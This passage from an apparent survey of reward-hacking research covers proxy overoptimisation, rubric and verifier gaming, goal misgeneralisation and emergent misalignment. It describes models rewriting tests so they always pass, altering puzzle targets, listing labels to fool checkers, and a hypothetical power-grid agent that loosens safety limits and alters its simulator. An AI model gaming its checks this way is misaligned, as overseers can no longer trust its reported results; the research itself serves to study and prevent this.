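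Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved in *Sail into the Headwind* that several standard training methods make this mistake, including direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy from pairwise comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Their example has three possible answers, and the data cover the good answer A well but the poor answer C hardly at all. If A's true reward is 1 higher than C's, the usual formula for comparisons gives C a 27 percent chance of being preferred to A. If C wins its only comparison, training raises C's score relative to A's, however thin the evidence. With rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting policy has at least a 10 percent chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available one.

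That 10 percent is the 37 percent chance that exactly one comparison involves C, multiplied by the 27 percent chance that this comparison gives the wrong result. The figure holds for any dataset size only if C's share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows. That condition would be artificial for a short list of answers, but a state space too large to sample will always contain options that the data cover about once, however much data developers collect.

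The opposite error can also occur, when a good answer with little coverage loses its only comparison by chance and training then makes it rarer. Rashidinejad and Tian give a case where the starting model is already the best available and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10 percent.

The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, does not prevent either error. The penalty depends on distance from the starting model, regardless of where data are scarce. If the starting model already gives answer C a third of the time, raising that to half the time adds only a small penalty. Rashidinejad and Tian note one exception, a method with a stronger penalty that has a proven guarantee when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. Developers lose that guarantee if they reuse comparisons collected from other models.

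### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much designers must tell a very capable agent about what they want before it can safely optimise what they told it. In their model, an outcome is a whole future, such as everything a power company's coding agent will receive in prompts, data and logs. The intended objective $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designers supply a proxy $r$, which also depends only on the outcome, and they cannot revise it once the agent starts learning about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

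Two baselines show what a lack of information costs:

- $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the intended objective. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot run by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there.
- $\overline V$ is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimising a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot maximising the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world to produce whatever images that network happened to score highly.

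Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where $\overline V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it, so that pursuing an arbitrary goal skilfully is much worse than acting without skill. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which can be anywhere from $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ up to $V_0$, where $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under arbitrary optimisation. This definition is weaker than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because with the threshold at $V_0$, anything worse than an untrained policy would count.

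In their more concrete power-company example, the proxy rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent taking random actions would probably never get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

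The last ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments that the designers consider possible. Let $p_{\text{att}}$ be the attainability of the easiest outcome to reach. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem states that if expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

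$$I(r^*; r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \overline V + \overline\sigma/2\right),$$

where

$$d(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The left side is the mutual information between the intended objective and the proxy. A fixed-length message, whether a written specification or a file of human ratings, must contain at least that many bits to produce the proxy.

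With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, $d$ is 2.33 bits. If the easiest outcome has an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy must carry about 2.3 billion bits.

A simplified case from the paper shows where the billion comes from. All outcomes fall at random into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. Nobody knows which one when the designers write the proxy. Each outcome has a 1 percent chance of being safe, independently of the others.

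1. Whichever group is attainable, the agent will bring about the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest.
2. A proxy with no information puts a safe outcome at the top of a group 1 percent of the time.
3. To raise that to 50 percent, the proxy needs at least 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes in that group.
4. Information about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the proxy needs 2.33 bits for each of the billion groups. Spreading the effort unevenly between groups does not reduce the total.

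The proxy therefore amounts to a contingency plan for a billion possible worlds, of which the agent will face one.

2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes. A rater's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so ratings alone would require more than two billion comparisons. But the text used in pre-training runs to terabytes, and the theorem doesn't restrict where the information comes from. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they have larger numbers in mind. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the factor $d$ reflects how hard it is to pick out some safe outcome, which can take far less information than writing one down in full. For $d$ to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about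 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That is conceivable, since almost no random string of log entries describes a working power grid, but the claim that the requirement is prohibitive then depends largely on an assumption about how rare safe outcomes are.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is that rewards are independent across outcomes. Taken literally, this means that two futures for the power grid that differ in one log entry are as unrelated in value as an ordinary day and a blackout, so nobody could learn anything about one outcome from another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the premise in their second theorem. It divides outcomes into known cells, with rewards constant within each cell and independent between cells. The bound has the same form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the attainability of the easiest cell to reach.

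They argue that this makes little difference. If each policy leads to one definite outcome, and similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, then a cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome inside it, and the bound keeps its factor of a billion. This conclusion depends on the second assumption. If a cell contains a billion outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a billion and independently of the rest, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63 percent, and the bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to 3.7. Real cells presumably lie between these extremes. "The lights stay on all year" describes an enormous number of possible logs, and a competent operator can bring about one of them in almost any environment, which suggests that the bound is small for some important cells.

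The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what an agent could bring about. This is doubtful, because people formed their wants in a world where some outcomes, such as heated homes, are both common and valued.

Another premise is that the designers fix the objective in advance and score only outcomes. Fixing it in advance has the larger effect on the number of bits required. If the designers could wait until they knew which group of outcomes was attainable, they would have to convey information about only that group, and the requirement in the simplified case would drop to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues likewise recommend updating the proxy while the agent works, so that designers can react to what they see the agent do and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They accept that designers can usually patch any one failure after finding it, but are concerned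 that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

Objectives can score actions as well as outcomes. Training a model to imitate people does this, as does a grader that reads an agent's commands and penalises an unauthorised deletion regardless of the outcome. The theorem does not apply to objectives that score actions, although they can be wrong in other ways. Marklund and colleagues concentrate on outcome-based rewards because these could let a system do things no person knows how to do. For example, a designer could reward a cure for cancer without being able to describe the steps.

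Finally, the theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment perfectly and finds the exact best policy for the proxy. Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they note that companies often stop reinforcement learning early and release a model with fixed weights, so the model is not explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective while in use. They leave open for future work whether it behaves as if it were.

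Their third theorem concerns weaker optimisation. Let $P_0$ be an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and let $f(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$. An optimiser that pays a penalty for moving away from $P_0$ chooses policies with probabilities

$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda f(\pi)},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure. However few bits the designers can send, there is some proxy within that budget and some $\lambda$ above zero for which the expected true reward exceeds $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others.

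The proof uses a proxy that equals a small multiple $k$ of the true reward plus random noise. At $\lambda = 0$, the expected true reward rises at a rate of $k$ times the variance in true value among the starting policies. If half of them are worth 0.4 and half 0.6, and $k$ is 0.1, the rate is 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$. This initial gain is guaranteed but can be tiny, and the guarantee depends on the noise being unrelated to the true reward. If raters systematically prefer flattery to accuracy, even the first step may lower the true reward. Rashidinejad and Tian's results are compatible with this theorem, because the true reward can rise on average over the noise and still fall in some datasets. The theorem does not give the pressure at which the true reward starts to fall, but researchers have looked for that point in training experiments.

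### Reaching agreement over many states

Nayebi (2025) treated alignment as a communication problem in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asking how long people and capable AI agents would need to coordinate. In the later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) gives upper and lower limits and draws a conclusion about reward hacking.

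The model has $N$ participants, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states. The participants start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and take turns announcing their current estimate of each objective. They agree when, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any two participants' estimates of the same objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, a database administrator and an agent who know different facts about a system might each estimate how safe a planned change is, then revise their estimates after hearing each other's.

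Nayebi proves that ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power will agree after a number of messages of order

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The first term is the time the participants need to reach a common prior, a shared set of starting beliefs. Each participant's knowledge divides the states into groups, and the participant cannot tell apart the states within a group. As long as the participants' estimates differ, at least one message in every round of roughly $N$ messages surprises a listener and splits one of that listener's groups. Each participant's $D$ states can be split at most $D-1$ times, so $N$ participants need at most about $N^2D$ messages. The second term covers the rest of the conversation and does not contain $D$. It comes from a 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for participants who share a prior from the start.

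$D$ typically grows exponentially with the length of a state's description, so a term that is linear in $D$ does too. The system described earlier has 30 yes/no facts, so $D$ is about 1.07 billion. With two participants and one objective, the first term is about 4.3 billion messages, ignoring a constant factor.

This formula is only an upper bound, however, so it shows that this many messages are enough, not that they are necessary. Nayebi's lower bound for all possible methods of communication is of order $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, which does not depend on $D$. It does grow with the number of objectives, and would become huge if every state needed its own objective. Nayebi proves a lower bound that includes $D$ only for a narrower class of methods, where participants first construct a common prior in a particular way and no single bit can change their beliefs by more than a fixed factor.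 That bound multiplies $D$ by the distance between the participants' starting beliefs, so it is much lower when those beliefs are similar.

Participants with limited computing power have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, and Nayebi's upper limit is then exponential in $D$. Even for two participants with a common prior and very loose tolerances, one version of the formula gives about $10^{10^{13}}$ basic operations. This is an upper limit for one procedure, and a better procedure might need far fewer. The argument for the corresponding lower limit is similar to the missed-state calculation. If two participants' beliefs differ only about an event of probability $p$, sampling needs on the order of $1/p$ samples to find the difference. Nayebi chooses an event whose probability shrinks like $e^{-D}$, so the number of samples is exponential in $D$.

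Nayebi concludes from these limits that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because finite sampling leaves rare, high-loss states with too little coverage. The theorems support the claim about coverage, but they do not include an agent that maximises a proxy or a comparison between its proxy reward and its true reward, so the conclusion about reward hacking needs a further argument. An event of probability $e^{-D}$ with $D$ in the billions would never occur by chance. It matters only if something steers the agent towards it, as optimisation did in Rashidinejad and Tian's examples.

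Agreement is also a weaker condition than alignment. The participants agree on averages, and states they all consider improbable contribute almost nothing to an average. Nayebi notes that the framework can also represent rare events, though this would require choosing objectives that single them out. Even then, an agent that shares a person's estimate of what is safe may not act on it.

Nayebi recommends keeping the number of objectives small and concentrating tests on the parts of the state space where failure would do most harm. Without such targeting, the sampling formula gives about 3 million samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million hazard. Testers need only about 3,000 if they know roughly where to look and can construct situations in which the hazard occurs once in a thousand cases.

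### Testing requirements instead of states

If human values have structure, a learner does not need to visit every state. A person who learns not to delete customer records without asking applies the rule to servers and file names that never came up in the lesson. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua build their proposal on this kind of generalisation. They represent what designers want as a large population of requirements, each with its own way of measuring failure, distribution of situations and limit on acceptable loss.

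Their main example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. A model can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving slightly better while responding worse to rare hazards. Their scheme makes avoiding hazards a separate requirement, tested mostly in hazardous situations, so it can have a large weight even though hazards are rare on the road. Once the car meets the imitation requirement, it gets no credit for imitating better, so further improvement in imitation cannot make up for a collision.

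Their clearest result is a test for a finished system. An evaluator draws requirements at random from the population, draws fresh situations for each, and accepts the system only if it passes in every situation. With 600 requirements and 35 situations for each, or 21,000 situations in total, a system that violates more than 1 percent of the requirements by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. This bound does not depend on the size of the state space or the network.

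Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate their mis-alignment gap between the training requirements and the whole population. Their method combines many rough checks with a few thorough ones. It needs a number of situations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ for an accuracy of $\epsilon$, and they prove that no method can do better in general. A simpler method that checks every requirement equally thoroughly needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^3$.

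These guarantees don't depend on the size of the state space because testers sample requirements instead of states, but the sample can still miss rare requirements. A requirement that makes up one-millionth of the population will be absent from about 99.94 percent of samples of 600. The test also permits violations of up to 1 percent of the requirements, which could include the rule about customer records. Its value therefore depends on whether the population includes the important requirements and gives them enough weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the system under test. The test also assumes that the system behaves the same way when deployed, and that developers draw new requirements after using the results to change the system.

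For training, they propose to put more weight on whichever requirements the current model fails, train again, and repeat. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each task. They prove that it satisfies all the training requirements on average over that random choice, provided that some single model satisfies every requirement by some margin and the training procedure finds a nearly best model for every weighting it encounters. With 1,000 requirements, an effective margin of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, their theorem guarantees that about 31,700 rounds are enough, where each round trains a model.

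The reply from structure depends on a system trained on some requirements also satisfying others, but none of these theorems shows that it will. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this the main question they leave open. A standard bound applies when the set of possible models is finite and developers know each model's exact loss on every training requirement. For networks with a billion 16-bit weights and an accuracy of 0.1, the bound gives about 550 billion training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that such bounds are often too loose to explain how well neural networks generalise even in ordinary learning, so the true number could be far smaller. They do not yet have a theorem that gives a useful estimate for such networks.

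## Training experiments: what happens as the proxy is pushed harder

The proofs show that an imperfect proxy can diverge from the intended objective, but not how soon this happens in a real training run. In experiments that look for this point, researchers train an agent on the proxy and plot its proxy score over time alongside a second score, usually called the true or gold score, which they trust more and don't use for training. The warning sign is a proxy score that keeps rising after the true score starts to fall, because anyone watching only the training reward would mistake this for steady progress.

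### A grid with a trap

Singha's grid world, where the agent had an observed return of 57.8 and a true return of −19.8, is simple enough to follow move by move. The agent starts in the corner of a six-by-six grid and has 40 moves. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 4 points each time it enters the trap square near the middle. The agent uses Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of the future reward for each move from each square, corrects the estimate for a move after making it, and usually picks the move with the highest estimate.

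The agent needs six moves to reach the trap and two more for each return visit, so it can make at most 18 visits per episode. After 500 episodes, it averaged 16.2 visits per episode across ten runs. Finishing earns 10 points once, while the loop earns 4 points every second move until time runs out, so the agent came to estimate a higher value for the loop than for finishing.

This experiment is weak evidence about language models. The grid has only 144 combinations of square and move, so in up to 20,000 moves of training the agent could try each one more than a hundred times. It also had no habits from earlier training that might have steered it towards or away from the trap. Singha decided in advance that the trap would be harmful and highly rewarded. The experiment confirms that a standard algorithm will learn to follow a rewarded loop instead of reaching the goal, but it can't show how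 often real rewards contain such a loop or how easily a language model would find one.

It also does not show that hacking gets worse in larger environments. Singha reports trap counts of 111 and 141 for two larger grids, but these cannot be per-episode counts like the 16.2, because an episode has only 60 moves.

### The over-optimisation curve

OpenAI researchers measured the effect in language models in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (weights). This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each proxy's scores and used the large model to score the policy's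 answers.

To measure optimisation pressure they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the answers that the trained policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made each answer. If every answer the policy now gives had become ten times more probable, the KL divergence would be 2.3. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true score under reinforcement learning followed

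$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where zero is the starting policy's average score. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the slope of the curve is $0.5 - 0.5\log d$. The score therefore peaks where $\log d = 1$, at a $d$ of about 2.7, with a value of 1.36. It is back to zero at a $d$ of about 7.4, and at $d = 10$ it is −1.5, so a policy trained that far is worse than the one the developers started with. The corresponding KL divergences are about 7.4 at the peak and 55 at the return to zero.

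Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. In the worked example, halving $b$ would move the peak from 2.7 to about 20 and raise its height from 1.36 to 5.0.

The curve turns down, whereas under the benign form of Goodhart's law it would have kept rising, so the proxies in this study must have had a worse kind of error. The researchers attribute most of the fall to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

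KL divergence is a good measure of pressure only within one training method. The study also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only 5.9, and best-of-$n$ both improved the true score and over-optimised at much smaller KL divergences than reinforcement learning. Rewording that affects neither score can increase KL divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably while barely increasing it. The usual KL penalty did not improve the true score at any given KL divergence, so its effect was like stopping training early.

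Later work supports the general shape more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the true score, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well.

The 2022 study found that more comparisons helped but did not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true score and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score they could reach with a proxy grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which is only 40 percent higher at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. According to their theory,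 the KL divergence that developers should allow grows with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from an existing model instead of training a policy, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

### Sudden drops

The true reward can fall abruptly instead of following a smooth curve, which makes it harder for developers to stop near the peak. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for an Atari game and simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose control. They trained agents whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped sharply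 once the network passed a certain size.

In one traffic experiment, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake. The average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never got anywhere. A developer could not have predicted this from the smaller agents' results.

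Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. Giving a traffic agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then reduced it, although Pan and colleagues classify this proxy as harmless in their overview of the nine. Another Atari proxy, which rewarded a plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, worked well because better agents survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which earned points in the real game.

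The 2022 language-model study, in contrast, found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score at almost the same KL divergence. It tested only those two sizes, but newer experiments with rubrics suggest the same pattern.

### Rubric graders

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers can write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and have a language model check an answer against each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for five passes over 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The grader during training was either a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models supplied the true score.

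Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 percent on science prompts. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent for medicine and between 19 and 28 percent for science. The most common mistake was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. Under the weak grader, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters had similar results to the 7-billion-parameter policy, with shares that started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

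On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Even the strong grader could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained medical model to the untrained one on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

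The fall was steeper in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which also tested its cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps, or about 154,000 graded answers. The true score came from physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat run with intermediate measurements, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of these was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

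The rubric reward was a weighted sum, so an answer could make up for missing the important decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. The researchers confirmed this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then changed the training one element at a time:

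| Training reward | Rubric score | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Shorter answers were hardly better, but changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss. A KL penalty restored the physicians' score only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning, much as in the 2022 study. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed the loss on criteria missing from the rubric. The table shows that adding up the points is also a cause, although most of the loss remained when the researchers stopped doing so.

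With the same method, the true score fell by 11.2 points on science tasks and 7.1 on dialogue tasks, but rose by 16.0 on writing tasks. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

### Coding tasks with automatic tests

An automatic test does not depend on a grader's opinion, but Wang and colleagues point out that it typically checks only the result, not how the model reached it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of what happens when such a test accepts bad answers. In one, training is robust to these errors and any hacking comes from the model's earlier training. In the other, reinforcement learning amplifies the hacking.

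The most useful experiment on this question, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), measures the true reward exactly. It gives models a puzzle in which they must combine some numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one program file and a second file tests it, but the model can change both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the solution solves the original puzzle. An attempt that earns only the proxy reward counts as a hack. The experiment is modelled on a kind of test tampering that researchers had documented in companies' training runs.

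Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning for five passes over 4,000 puzzles. Six got better at the puzzles and did not learn to hack. The other two learned to hack, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, ended up hacking about 60 percent of the time. It did this by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the resistant models, but first trained them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 190 of these (1.2 percent) had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3 percent of the time by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Llama 3.1-8B received the same extra training and stayed near zero. Models that did learn to hack also hacked on other programming tasks.

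These results fit parts of both accounts, and Shang and colleagues' guarantee about very rare outputs suggests how. Suppose that each puzzle gets eight attempts per pass, for 160,000 attempts in all. A hack with a starting probability of one in a million has about a 15 percent chance of appearing at all, while one that starts at 1 percent would appear about 1,600 times even if training did nothing to encourage it. Copying o4-mini's solutions plausibly made the hack common enough to appear repeatedly during training, and reinforcement learning then made it more frequent.

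To test the effect of the share of hacks directly, Khalifa and colleagues held the number of copied solutions at 2,000 and made 5, 10 or 20 percent of them hacks. All three of the small models they tested started hacking later when the share was 5 percent. Llama 3.2-3B still reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent at every share, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19 percent with the lowest share and at roughly 50 percent with the higher two. Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-3B's rates were all below the 60 percent it reached with no copied solutions. The honest solutions in the set may have taught it enough about the puzzle that hacking offered less advantage.

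Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for a similar pattern in finished models. The models had to find a general rule, such as that trains with red cars go east, but the checker only tested whether the answer gave the right label for each example. Models trained with automatically checked rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, tended to list each example's label instead, which passes the check. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained this way, did not do this. This is weaker evidence about cause than Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, because the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

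Attempts to hack can also fail. For *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 programming solutions written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty (8.6 percent) contained a hacking pattern, usually memorised answers to the sample cases, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. Memorising sample answers does not help with tests the model has not seen, whereas the models in the puzzle experiment could rewrite the test itself.

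### How far to trust the true score

These experiments can establish causes because researchers can start several runs from the same model and change only the grader, the share of hacks or how points are combined. The true score is exact for a number puzzle or a traffic simulation, but for medical advice or dialogue it is usually another model's rating, which is also a proxy.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends the use of such judges on the grounds that a constant bias cannot make a judge's curve fall while the proxy rises. A judge that scores every answer two points too high, for example, just shifts the whole curve up. This argument works only if the bias is fixed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus noise plus a bias that depends on the answer. If a judge scores long answers too low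 and training makes answers longer, the score used to measure true quality can fall even when the quality of the advice has not changed.

Judges sometimes disagree widely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared science answers from before and after training without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answer in 1.2 percent of pairs, the other in 90.3 percent. Both preferred the untrained model on medical answers, so the medical result is better supported. The 2022 curves have a related limitation, because they leave out any difference between the 6-billion-parameter reward model and what people want.

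Developers training a model for real work often have no true score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that it can be impossible to determine how many accepted answers were correct, even from the complete record of a training run with automatic checks. For rubric training, Mahmoud and colleagues found a partial substitute for the true score, a measure that compares how probable the model's rubric-guided answers are with and without the rubric in its context. In their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. To check whether it also works on a new kind of task, developers would first need a trusted score for that task.

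## Training experiments: what narrow training teaches beyond the task

In the red-door maze, two different goals earned identical rewards during training, and the same can happen with language models. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing its grader's judgement behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

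Far more than two goals can fit the same training. Suppose that in a video game three things always happen together: the agent touches a coin, stands next to a wall and is at the far right of the level. There are eight possible combinations of these being true or false. Training shows only two of them, all true (with a reward) and all false (without one). A complete rule about what earns the reward must also cover the other six, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit the training data. "Touch the coin" is one of them and "get to the far right" is another. Adding levels with the coin in the middle would eliminate 32 of the rules, including "get to the far right".

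### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation in CoinRun, a game where an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. A program generates widely varied levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

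*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps, and the agent reached the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. The success rate alone does not show that the agent was seeking the coin, because an agent can bump into a coin that lies on its route. A baseline agent used for comparison reached the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. The remaining difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

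The agent could have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall, and either would explain this behaviour. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the agent ran past the point where its critic predicted the most reward.

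Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. For a path $\tau$, let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be its average probability under agents that pursue various goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its average probability under policies that pursue none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low in the new environment and, on average over the policy's paths,

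$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid environment, one calculation gave a 99.99 percent probability that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 7 percent for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger environments, so it has little direct use for language models.

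Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. A maze agent needed more variation. It had learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese always was, and kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region. In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow line. When the agent was offered a red line and a yellow gem instead, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. To make it look for lines, designers would have needed to vary the colour, which they might not have thought of in advance.

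### Insecure code and harmful answers

Training a language model on one task sometimes changes its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took finished language models and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security vulnerabilities. The models then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog post on this line of research, mentions a model that advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines.

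The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original figures as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, so most answers in both sets were not misaligned. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

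*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The educational control used nearly the same code as the training that produced the effect, and changed mainly the reason for writing it.

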